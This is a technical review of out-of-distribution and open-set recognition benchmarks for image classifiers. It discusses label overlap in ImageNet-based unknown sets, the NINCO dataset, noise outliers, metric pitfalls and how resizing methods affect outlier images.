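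The poor result for the largest logit shows that a finding on small images may not hold at this scale. On CIFAR-10, Vaze and colleagues found that known images had longer feature vectors than unknown ones. They recommended the logit because it keeps information about vector length, much of which softmax removes. On large ImageNet networks, however, Cruz and colleagues found that unknown images generally had the longer vectors.

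### Known objects in "unknown" images

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) warn in *COSTARR* that the ImageNet-21K-P splits overlap with ImageNet-1K by more than 40%. They cite Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found objects from known classes in 41.6% of the images in the hard split and 53.4% in the easy one. These are percentages of images, so they don't mean that 40% of the classes are duplicates.

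Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each dataset they examined and checked them for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five points, so the true figure for the hard split could be between 37% and 46%. The gap between the two splits is too large to be chance. Surprisingly, the easy split has more overlap. This may be partly because the splits use the total distance to all the known classes, which can place a subtype of one known class among the distant classes.

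Some of the overlap is in the class labels. The benchmark includes "rainbow lorikeet" as an unknown class even though "lorikeet" is a known class. ImageNet-21K mixes broad and narrow categories, and a category can overlap with a known class without being its parent or child in WordNet. For example, most pictures of a "police dog" show a German shepherd. Other overlap comes from additional objects in the image, and removing classes by name can't fix it. A photograph labelled "table knife" may also show a plate, which is a known class.

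Palechor and colleagues' protocols avoid the lorikeet problem because no ImageNet-1K class is a parent of another. But a photograph labeled with an unknown class can still happen to show a known one. In P1, for example, a photograph of furniture with a dog on it would count as unknown.

Overlap also limits the score of a perfect detector. Suppose a detector gives a score of 1 to every image that contains a known-class object and 0 to every other image, and let $p$ be the share of "unknown" images that contain such an object. The detector accepts exactly these images, so its FPR95 is $p$. They also tie with the real known images, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correctly ordered pair:

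$$
\text{AUROC} = (1 - p) \times 1 + p \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{p}{2}
$$

The next table applies this formula to some of the datasets in the audit. Places contains scenes, Species and iNaturalist contain photographs of living things, and Textures contains patterns.

| "Unknown" images | Share with known objects | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.703 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.715 |
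| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% | 0.733 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% | 0.792 |
| Textures (43 categories) | 20.0% | 0.900 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.976 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.988 |

A flawed detector can score higher than a perfect one. On the easy split, Vaze and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.787 with the largest logit, well above the perfect detector's 0.733. Even if it separated every truly unknown image from the known ones, it would need an AUROC of at least 0.60 on the overlapping images to reach 0.787. It must therefore tend to score known objects in these images lower than known objects in the ordinary test images, perhaps because they are small, partly hidden or in the background. The benchmark counts rejecting these images as a success, even though they contain known objects.

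This overlap can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detector A accepts 90% of the overlapping images in the hard split and 10% of the truly unknown ones. Detector B accepts 50% and 20%, so it is worse on both groups. The benchmark gives A a false positive rate of 0.416 × 90% + 0.584 × 10%, or 43%. B gets 0.416 × 50% + 0.584 × 20%, or 32%, and so appears better.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect with a ViT and two detection methods, the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. When they removed the overlapping images from the Species sample, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the softmax score and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The overlap had made both methods look worse than they were and the difference between them look smaller.

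### A set checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a clean set of unknown images called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and others show food, scenes or objects found in nursing homes.

They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and rejected it if it fitted any of the names listed for a known class. The Sumatran orangutan failed because the everyday name of the known class "orangutan" covers it, even though that class also lists the scientific name of the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal passed because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion.

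They then looked at every image themselves. The screen showed a ViT's five most likely labels for each image, as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible, if they couldn't decide, or if the unknown object itself was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. The remaining images could still contain known objects that both the ViT and the person overlooked, but this check is far stricter than filtering by class name.

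Results on NINCO vary widely between classes. The ViT with the Mahalanobis distance had the best average, yet it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, a species that networks often mistake for a sea lion. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each class as well as the average.

On the older datasets, the best method for this ViT was instead ViM, which also uses the network's features. NINCO also has different classes, so the cleaning may not be the only reason for the change. A researcher can separate the two effects by comparing each old dataset with its own cleaned version, using the 2,715 clean images that remained from the audit samples.

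### When the network has already seen the class

Pretraining on the "unknown" classes is a problem here, as it was with TinyImageNet. In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, the ViT departed from the general trend, and it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the unknown classes with their labels. For birds, cars and aircraft, they avoided the problem by starting from a network pretrained on Places photographs without labels.

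A test is arguably still open-set when pretraining has covered the unknown classes, because the final classifier has outputs only for the known classes and must reject everything else. Many people who deploy a classifier start from a pretrained network, so a benchmark that bans pretrained networks would be a poor test of the systems in use. However, the score may depend on what the network learned about the unknown classes during pretraining. A new product or a rare species may be missing from the pretraining data, and rejection matters most in such cases.

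The results on NINCO suggest that a model won't necessarily reject a class just because it has seen that class before. The table gives the average FPR95 over the 64 classes. CLIP learns to match images with captions. Its zero-shot version is not trained on ImageNet-1K and compares each image with the names of the known classes.

| Network | Earlier training | Accuracy | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, best method |
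|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 80.4% | 72.4% | 62.1% |
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 86.2% | 64.9% | 53.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L, zero-shot | CLIP only | 74.3% | – | 67.1% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K cut the ViT's best error rate by about half, more likely because the model learned better general features than because it had seen the test classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in the gain between NINCO classes that appear in ImageNet-21K and those that don't. However, the two groups also differ in difficulty, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

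A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K images recognises 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. The ViT trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K accepts nearly all of them as known, so having learned about fur seals didn't help it reject them.

CLIP's training captions cover so many subjects that it has probably seen most of NINCO's classes in some form, yet zero-shot CLIP does worse on NINCO than a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. Nobody can reliably list the classes such a model hasn't seen, so "unknown" can only mean "not among the names the classifier may use", and the benchmark's builder should state this weaker meaning. If the training classes are on record, the builder can report results for seen and unseen classes separately, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did.

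### The datasets behind PostMax and COSTARR

The evaluations of PostMax and COSTARR show how researchers now combine these datasets. COSTARR detects unknowns by comparing an image's features with the average for the predicted class, both before and after the last layer applies its weights. Both papers mainly use networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, which avoids most questions about earlier exposure.

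Each method also needs a threshold before the final test. The researchers choose it using a surrogate set of unknown images and known images from ImageNetV2, a later collection with the same classes. They then measure accuracy at that threshold on the ImageNet-1K validation images and several sets of unknowns.

| | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate unknowns | 9,800 images from the hard split | 10,000 images from OpenImage-O |
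| Unknowns in the main test | iNaturalist, NINCO, OpenImage-O, Textures, Places, SUN, easy split | iNaturalist, NINCO, rest of OpenImage-O, Textures |
| Reported separately | hard split, with the easy split as surrogate | Places, SUN, easy split, hard split |

Rabinowitz and colleagues moved SUN, another collection of scenes, to the supplement with the other heavily overlapping sets. On Places, with a large ViT, PostMax scored slightly higher than COSTARR, 0.765 to 0.754. The researchers looked at every image that PostMax rejected and COSTARR accepted, and found that each one visibly overlapped with the ImageNet training images. This supports the idea that the overlap penalised the better detector. But COSTARR is their own method, and they checked only the images on which it had lost points.

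On the hard split, PostMax is less accurate than the plain softmax score with Hiera-H (0.634 versus 0.673). Cruz and colleagues suggest that the split's unknown classes are so similar to the known ones that it tests fine distinctions between categories rather than typical open-set recognition. Overlap could be another reason. The threshold probably matters too, because PostMax has the higher AUROC on the same images (0.77 versus 0.73).

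Changing the surrogate can reverse a ranking even when the network and the test images stay the same. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on iNaturalist with both surrogates. With the hard split, PostMax had an accuracy of 0.571 and the softmax score 0.702. With OpenImage-O, PostMax rose to 0.762 and the softmax score to 0.745. The hard split contains more known objects and more similar classes than OpenImage-O, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the change.

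OpenImage-O is the cleaner choice. The audit found that 4.9% of it overlaps with the known classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues say 20% at one point, but the 20.2% figure is for ImageNet-O. Their results on OpenImage-O still need some caution because the surrogate and test images come from the same source, so the threshold was fitted to images similar to those in the test. NINCO is a harder test. With Hiera-H, COSTARR reaches an AUROC of 0.907 on NINCO, compared with 0.963 on OpenImage-O and 0.973 on iNaturalist.

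## Taking unknown images from other datasets or from noise

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image in NINCO by eye. Adding unknown images takes much less work if the benchmark's builder borrows a whole dataset of other classes without checking it, or generates noise.

### The MNIST sets

Yoshihashi and colleagues used three outlier sets for MNIST, each with 10,000 images. The first contains Omniglot characters. For the second, called Noise, they drew each pixel value uniformly at random from 0 to 1. For the third, called MNIST-Noise, they laid MNIST test digits over such noise.

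MNIST-Noise shows MNIST digits on noisy backgrounds, so it contains no unknown class. A 3 on a noisy background is still a 3, but the benchmark counts it as unknown, and a classifier that labels it 3 loses points. A detector that accepted only images of known digits would accept every image in both MNIST-Noise and ordinary MNIST, giving it an AUROC of 0.5. The set tests only whether a method detects a change in the images' appearance.

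The table gives macro-F1 at a threshold of 0.5. Some networks learned only to label digits, and others also learned to reconstruct each image from a short list of numbers. CROSR measures how far an image's logits and these numbers lie from each class's average. The method in the last row replaces this distance with a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the known data.

| Training | Detection | Omniglot | MNIST-Noise | Noise |
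|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Softmax | 0.592 | 0.641 | 0.826 |
| Labels only | OpenMax | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.890 |
| Labels and reconstruction | Softmax | 0.595 | 0.801 | 0.829 |
| Labels and reconstruction | OpenMax | 0.780 | 0.816 | 0.826 |
| Labels and reconstruction | CROSR | 0.793 | 0.827 | 0.826 |
| Labels and reconstruction | One-class SVM | 0.702 | 0.976 | 0.979 |

CROSR scores slightly higher on Noise than on Omniglot, but its 0.826 on Noise is about what a classifier would get if it rejected none of the noise images. Suppose a classifier accepts all 10,000 noise images and labels them all as 8. The F1-score for 8 drops to 2,000/12,000, or 0.17, and the score for "unknown" is zero. The other nine digits keep their scores of about 0.992, so macro-F1 is (9 × 0.992 + 0.17 + 0)/11, or 0.827.

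Six of the seven combinations of training and detection in the main comparison score between 0.826 and 0.829 on Noise, probably because all six accept nearly all of it. A classifier that rejected about 60% of the noise and spread the rest evenly over the digits would score about the same, but six combinations would be unlikely to score so similarly that way. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably not have rejected much of it either.

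A classifier that rejects no unknown images gets a lower macro-F1 on Omniglot. If it accepts all 10,000 characters and spreads them evenly over the ten digits, each digit has an F1-score of about 0.67, and macro-F1 is about 0.61. The softmax rule's 0.592 is therefore close to the score for rejecting nothing, while CROSR's 0.793 means it rejects many of the characters. Macro-F1 depends on which labels the accepted unknowns receive, so scores on two outlier sets can't be compared without knowing how many unknown images were rejected in each.

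The threshold probably explains most of the softmax rule's failure on Omniglot. Liang and colleagues tested the same rule on MNIST and Omniglot with a different, smaller network, and found an AUROC of 0.996 and an FPR95 of 0.2%. The Omniglot characters evidently scored below almost all the MNIST digits. But a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 can still accept nearly all the characters if their scores lie between 0.5 and, say, 0.95.

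### The CIFAR-10 sets

For CIFAR-10, Yoshihashi and colleagues used the outlier images that Liang and colleagues had collected for their method, ODIN. The four sets, ImageNet-crop, ImageNet-resize, LSUN-crop and LSUN-resize, have 10,000 images each and are named after the image source and the method used to reduce each image to 32 pixels square. The next table gives macro-F1 for a plain convolutional network and the more accurate DenseNet.

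| Network and training | Detection | ImageNet-crop | ImageNet-resize | LSUN-crop | LSUN-resize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, labels only | Softmax | 0.639 | 0.653 | 0.642 | 0.647 |
| Plain, labels only | OpenMax | 0.660 | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.668 |
| Plain, with reconstruction | OpenMax | 0.655 | 0.675 | 0.656 | 0.664 |
| Plain, with reconstruction | CROSR | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| DenseNet, labels only | OpenMax | 0.696 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
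| DenseNet, with reconstruction | OpenMax | 0.729 | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| DenseNet, with reconstruction | CROSR | 0.733 | 0.763 | 0.714 | 0.731 |

CROSR scores highest for both networks on all four sets. On the plain network, reconstruction training doesn't improve OpenMax, and switching from OpenMax to CROSR raises the score by 0.060 to 0.085. On DenseNet, the switch adds only 0.002 to 0.004, and nearly all of the gain comes from reconstruction training. The comparison includes no measure of spread, so the DenseNet results don't show that CROSR detects unknowns better than OpenMax does.

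### What the names leave out

The names ImageNet-crop and ImageNet-resize are misleading because both sets come from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Liang and colleagues made them from its 10,000 test images and called them TinyImageNet (crop) and TinyImageNet (resize), but Yoshihashi and colleagues dropped the "Tiny". A reader who sees only "ImageNet-crop" could easily assume it comes from the standard ImageNet with 1,000 classes and check the wrong list of classes for overlap with CIFAR-10.

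Images taken from another dataset can belong to known classes. TinyImageNet, for example, includes several breeds of dog, and "dog" is a known class in CIFAR-10. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) left out pairs of datasets that share many classes, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine of their ten. They kept TinyImageNet as a source of unknowns because it shares only a few classes and earlier papers had used it.

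"LSUN" can also refer to different sets of images. Liang and colleagues used the test images of all ten kinds of scene. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) chose three kinds, cut a square from each picture, shrank it and treated each kind as a separate outlier dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.938 on bedrooms, 0.917 on living rooms and 0.821 on towers, so the choice of scene alone changed the result by almost 0.12.

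Two papers that use the same files may still test on different images. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose ODIN's settings and tested on the rest, while Yoshihashi and colleagues report 10,000 test images per set. Yoshihashi and colleagues write that they resized or cropped the images themselves, but they link to the ODIN repository, so it isn't clear whether they used the already processed files. Tajwar and colleagues link to a different repository for the resized sets.

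Someone who builds a new outlier dataset can prevent most of this confusion by publishing the finished image files with a checksum, which lets others confirm that they have the same ones. The description should also state:

- the source dataset, its version, which part of it supplied the images and how many classes that part has
- any classes or images removed, and why
- how each image reached its final size, including the software and the random seed for crops
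- which images served for tuning and which for the final test
- for noise, the distribution of pixel values, any clipping or rounding, and the random seed

The benchmark's description should also report any colour changes. Omniglot's original images have dark strokes on a white background, the reverse of MNIST. If the benchmark's builder forgets to invert them, a method can reject every Omniglot character simply because the image is too bright.

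Noise images need the same care as photographs. Liang and colleagues drew Gaussian noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, then clipped it to the range from 0 to 1. About 62% of the values drawn fall outside that range, so clipping sets most pixel values to exactly 0 or 1. Gaussian noise with a smaller standard deviation would look very different. The softmax results for Gaussian and uniform noise are also swapped between the paper's main table and an appendix, so one of the two is mislabeled.

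### Is noise too easy?

ODIN changes the softmax score in two ways. It divides the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, and it shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the largest probability:

$$
S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x)\right)
$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, and $S(\tilde{x})$ is the detection score. The shift tends to raise the scores of known images more than those of unknown images, which widens the gap between them.

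With networks trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.992 and 1 for ODIN on both kinds of noise. When they tuned ODIN for DenseNet on each of the other outlier datasets, its FPR95 on noise never rose above 4.5%, so tuning on the noise itself doesn't explain the high AUROCs. Yoshihashi and colleagues left pure noise out of their CIFAR-10 tests because simple outlier-removal methods detect it easily. A program could detect it without a classifier, since neighbouring pixels in uniform noise differ by a third of the full range on average.

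Some methods have trouble rejecting noise, though. Liang and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on 80 classes of CIFAR-100. With the plain softmax score and a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it accepted 100% of the uniform noise (AUROC 0.643) and 98.5% of the Gaussian noise (AUROC 0.804).

A network may respond to all images of random noise in nearly the same way, which could explain an AUROC of 0.804 with an FPR95 of 98.5%. Suppose all the noise images get the same score and 80% of known images score higher. The AUROC is then 0.80. The threshold that accepts 95% of known images lies below the noise images' score, so FPR95 is 100%. If the noise images scored slightly below that threshold, FPR95 would be zero. In such a case, testing on 10,000 noise images gives hardly more information than testing on one.

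A method that does better on noise may also do worse on new classes. In Yoshihashi and colleagues' MNIST results, replacing CROSR's distance with the one-class SVM raises macro-F1 on Noise from 0.826 to 0.979 but lowers it from 0.793 to 0.702 on Omniglot, the only outlier set with new characters. The SVM still has the higher average over the three outlier sets (0.886 versus 0.815) because the other two consist of noise or contain it.

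There is a theoretical reason to expect results on noise to transfer poorly. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, compare a classifier's expected loss on two distributions that have the same known images but different unknown ones. In a slightly simplified notation, they prove that

$$
|R_P(h) - R_Q(h)| \le \alpha \, d_h(P_u, Q_u) + \alpha \Lambda
$$

where $R_P(h)$ is the expected loss of classifier $h$ when the unknown images come from source $P_u$, $R_Q(h)$ is the same for source $Q_u$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the unknown images. The term $d_h$ measures how differently $h$ and a rival classifier can disagree on the two sources, and $\Lambda$ is the lowest combined loss that one classifier can have on both. For photographs and pixel noise, $d_h$ is likely to be large, because a rival can easily agree with $h$ on one source and disagree on the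 other. The bound then allows the two losses to be far apart. It doesn't prove that they are.

Fang and colleagues' training method represents unknown classes with generated samples, which can come from a uniform or Gaussian distribution. Anyone who includes noise in a benchmark should check whether a method was trained on similar noise.

### Noise at several levels of detail

Osada and colleagues follow an earlier procedure to make noise images of varying complexity. They fill an image with uniform noise, replace each κ × κ block of pixels with its average (average pooling), and resize the result to the original dimensions. Noise-1 has no pooling, Noise-2 uses 2 × 2 blocks, and larger values of κ give coarser, simpler images.

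They tested several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the known data, using 1,024 known images and 1,024 noise images each time. One of them, the typicality test, uses a network that turns each image into a vector of 3,072 numbers. For known images, the vector's length should be close to √3,072, about 55.4, and the test flags images whose vectors have a length far from that. Its AUROC was 1 on Noise-1 but only 0.548 on Noise-2, close to chance, so it would have received a perfect score on a benchmark that used only unpooled noise.

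The softmax score fell only from 0.983 to 0.963. A third method, which compares two likelihoods, got 0.008 and 0.006. It almost always gave noise more normal scores than photographs, so reversing its scores would make it nearly perfect on noise.

Pooling changes the contrast as well as the complexity. Uniform values from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.289, and averaging κ² of them divides it by κ:

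$$
\sigma_\kappa = \frac{0.289}{\kappa}
$$

Noise-2 therefore has half the contrast of Noise-1. For larger images, Osada and colleagues also use Noise-32, which is almost plain grey. Its standard deviation is about 0.009, or a little over two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. If a detector's score changes along this series, the cause could be the block size or the falling contrast. To vary only the complexity, a benchmark builder can rescale the pixel values to the same standard deviation after pooling.

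### Held-out classes against borrowed images

Liang and colleagues compared the two protocols directly. They split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 known classes (CIFAR-80) and 20 unknown classes (CIFAR-20), and trained a DenseNet on the known classes. They then tested it on the unknown classes and on images from other datasets, including iSUN, another collection of scenes.

The table also lists the maximum mean discrepancy between each set and the known images. This distance is close to zero when two samples come from the same source. Liang and colleagues computed it from the images without using their class labels.

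| Unknown images | Distance | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 0.057 | 0.766 | 0.778 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.095 | 0.768 | 0.917 |
| iSUN, resized | 0.116 | 0.761 | 0.905 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.120 | 0.775 | 0.918 |
| TinyImageNet, crops | 0.40 | 0.834 | 0.962 |
| LSUN, crops | 0.43 | 0.846 | 0.962 |

On TinyImageNet crops, ODIN raises AUROC by almost 13 points and cuts FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7%. On the held-out classes, it raises AUROC by 1.2 points and cuts FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Two other networks gained 1.2 and 1.3 points there. ODIN's settings don't explain the small gains, because Liang and colleagues tuned them separately for CIFAR-20.

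They conclude that detection gets harder as unknown images become more like the known ones. The ODIN column broadly fits this, but the softmax column fits less well, because by that score the held-out classes are about as hard as any of the three resized sets. Yet ODIN improves detection on the resized sets by 14 or 15 points, so it must pick up something in those images that the softmax score misses. This could be their subjects, or it could be a trace left by resizing them to 32 pixels square, which would be a confound.

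To separate the two, a researcher could train a network on 180 classes of TinyImageNet, resized in the same way, and test it on the other 20. If ODIN's gain shrank to about a point, the change of source would be the likely cause of the larger gain seen before.

DenseNets trained on the full CIFAR datasets show the same pattern. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, ODIN raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.898. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 0.761 to 0.767. The results on TinyImageNet and LSUN alone would greatly overstate how much ODIN helps with new classes of similar photographs.

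Yoshihashi and colleagues make a good argument for outlier addition, which is that its images are varied. A classifier in use may receive a photo of a room, a page of handwriting or the output of a broken camera, and no split of CIFAR-100 contains all of those. If the classifier will receive such images, ODIN's 13 points are a real improvement, but they aren't evidence that it would recognise a new species of animal as unknown in a photograph like the ones it trained on.

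### Do rankings hold across outlier datasets?

Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested them on 16 pairs of known and unknown datasets. In the main comparison, they did not use outlier images to choose any method's settings. ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance each beat the softmax score on 14 of the 16 pairs, and the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12.

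The rankings are fairly stable in these results, so the claim in the paper's title that there is no true state of the art seems a little strong, though the exceptions matter. The next table gives the AUROC for the networks trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs.

| Unknown images | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.753 |
| STL-10 | 0.794 | 0.798 | 0.776 |
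| SVHN | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.881 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.812 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.869 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranks last on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which show new classes of everyday animals and vehicles, and first on SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN. Testing on only the last three sets would have made it look clearly best. The method can still rank first when the unknown images resemble the known ones, as it does with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, where it gets 0.897 against 0.867 for the softmax score.

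Two toy datasets show how such reversals can happen. Each has two known classes of points in a plane and a cluster of unknown points. In the first, the unknown points lie far beyond one of the known classes. A linear classifier grows more confident with distance from its boundary, so it is more confident about the unknown points than about any known point, and its softmax score has an AUROC of 0. The distance to the nearest training point separates known from unknown points perfectly. In the second dataset, the unknown points lie near the boundary, with a few stray known points around them. The softmax score then has an AUROC of 1, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of only 0.325.

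Tuning detection methods on outlier images can also change their ranking. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance this way, ODIN's AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN rose from 0.812 to 0.962, ahead of the Mahalanobis distance at 0.943. ODIN also moved slightly ahead on TinyImageNet.

The amount of training data had the largest effect. With a tenth of the known training images and no tuning on outliers, the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 3 pairs instead of 12. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis distance needs many images to estimate how the network's features vary together.

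At ImageNet scale, Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that the best method for one network differed between the older outlier datasets and NINCO. Wang and colleagues' strong correlation between benchmarks is compatible with these reversals, because when a comparison includes both weak and strong methods, the large gaps between them can produce a high correlation even if the top few change places on every dataset. An average over outlier datasets hides these changes and depends on which datasets it includes, so a benchmark should report results for each dataset separately.

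## What cropping and resizing do to an outlier image

A benchmark builder has to crop or shrink a photograph from TinyImageNet or LSUN to 32 by 32 pixels to use it with a CIFAR-10 network. A crop shows only a fragment of the scene in its original pixels, while resizing recomputes every pixel to fit the whole scene.

### What a crop leaves out

A 32-pixel-square crop covers a quarter of a TinyImageNet image, which is 64 pixels square, and one sixty-fourth of a photograph that is 256 pixels square.

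Many crops contain no whole object. Suppose a 20-by-20-pixel object sits in the middle of a TinyImageNet picture. A 32-by-32 crop can start at 33 positions in each direction, and 13 of these include the object's full width or height. A random crop therefore shows the whole object in 169 of 1,089 cases, or 16%, and it can never show the whole of an object more than 32 pixels wide.

A crop from a photograph of a piano may show only wallpaper. The crop still belongs to no known class, but a method could reject it because it shows no object or because one texture fills the frame, whereas the pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 usually show a whole animal or vehicle. Cropping may also help by chance, if it removes a dog that would have caused label overlap.

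Resizing can distort shapes as well as lose detail. Shrinking a photograph of 341 by 256 pixels straight to a square makes everything in it a quarter narrower relative to its height. Osada and colleagues avoided this by first cutting a square from the middle, but that loses a quarter of the scene.

### Aliasing

Shrinking a row of alternating black (0) and white (1) pixels by a factor of two gives different results depending on the method. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one source pixel for each output pixel. Here it copies every second pixel, so the new row is all black or all white, depending on which pixel it copies first. Averaging each pair gives an even grey of 0.5, which is how fine stripes look from a distance.

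Shrinking the same row by a factor of three produces false stripes. Nearest-neighbour copies the middle pixel of each group of three, which gives white, black, white, black. Each new stripe represents three source pixels, so the stripes are three times as wide as the original ones. Averaging each group gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, which keeps the false stripes but with a third of the contrast.

Aliasing occurs when an image is shrunk and detail too fine for the new size appears as a coarser pattern or as noise. The standard remedy is to blur the image before sampling it, using more blur for larger reductions.

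### From 256 pixels to 32

When an image shrinks from 256 to 32 pixels square, each output pixel replaces an 8 × 8 block of 64 source pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation uses one of them, and full averaging uses all 64. Plain bilinear interpolation uses the four pixels around a sample point and gives the closer ones more weight. Here the sample point is the middle of the block, which is equally far from all four pixels, so each gets a weight of 1/4 and the other 60 have no effect.

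The difference matters most for fine, irregular detail. If each source pixel contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, an output pixel with weights $w_i$ has a noise variance of

$$
\text{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) = \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2
$$

Nearest-neighbour keeps all of the variance. Plain bilinear keeps 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4, and full averaging keeps 1/64.

The result for bilinear interpolation also depends on whether the shrinking factor is odd or even. With an odd factor, the middle of the block falls on a single pixel, and bilinear interpolation uses only that pixel. The table shows the share of the noise variance that remains after shrinking to 32 pixels.

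| Source width | Source pixels per output pixel | Nearest | Plain bilinear | Full averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 96 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 224 | 49 | 1 | 1 | 1/49 |
| 256 | 64 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/64 |

These figures apply when the program puts its sample points in the middle of each block. If it puts them on the top-left pixel, plain bilinear interpolation reads only one pixel per block at all four sizes.

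Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, unlike those in independent noise. A clear sky looks the same after any of these operations because its neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. Leaves, hair and fabric behave more like noise. When nearest-neighbour resizing shrinks a 256-pixel photograph to 32 pixels, adjacent pixels in the result were eight pixels apart in the original, so they often differ sharply.

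### The same name for different filters

"Bilinear" resizing can mean different calculations in different image libraries. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) compared the resizing functions of four popular libraries. Pillow widens its filter in proportion to the shrinking factor, so its bilinear interpolation blurs the image before sampling it. OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow used a fixed filter width by default. TensorFlow 2 had an antialiasing option, but users had to switch it on.

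The name of an interpolation method refers to the shape of its filter. A box filter weights all pixels in an area equally, a bilinear filter is triangular, and bicubic and Lanczos filters are smoother curves that come closer to the ideal filter. For shrinking an image, the filter's width matters more than its shape. When Pillow's bilinear filter shrinks an image by a factor of eight, it covers 16 × 16 source pixels and reduces the noise variance to about 1/145 of its original value.

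Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of faces, which they shrank from 1,024 to 299 pixels square. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of the features that a network called Inception extracts from two sets of images. Identical sets have an FID of zero. Each FID in the table compares a set of images with the real photographs shrunk using Pillow's bicubic filter. In the first column of results, that set is the same photographs shrunk in other ways, and in the second, it is faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator.

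| Resizing of the second set | Filter width | FID, same photographs | FID, generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bicubic | adapts | 0 | 2.98 |
| Pillow, bilinear | adapts | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | fixed | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | fixed | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Nearest-neighbour | no filter | 7.43 | 10.67 |

Changing the filter's shape within Pillow shifted the photographs by a distance of 0.64, while using a fixed filter width shifted them by more than 4. By this measure, the real photographs were closer to generated faces resized the same way than to their own PyTorch versions.

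The second column resembles outlier addition because only one of the two sets changes. CIFAR images are already 32 pixels square, so the builder resizes only the unknown images. The FID between real and generated faces was 2.75 when PyTorch's bilinear function resized both sets, and 7.45 when Pillow's bicubic filter resized the real faces instead. Most of the 7.45 comes from the mismatch in resizing. The Inception network, whose features FID compares, isn't an open-set detector, but the result shows that a network's features can respond strongly to the resizing method, which many papers don't report.

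Defaults can change from one version of a library to the next, so a builder should record the version and the antialiasing setting, and test what the function actually does. One way is to fill a 256-pixel image with uniform noise between 0 and 1, shrink it to 32 pixels and measure the standard deviation of the result:

- about 0.29 means that the function reads one pixel per block
- about 0.14 means plain bilinear interpolation
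- about 0.036 means full averaging
- about 0.024 means a widened bilinear filter like Pillow's

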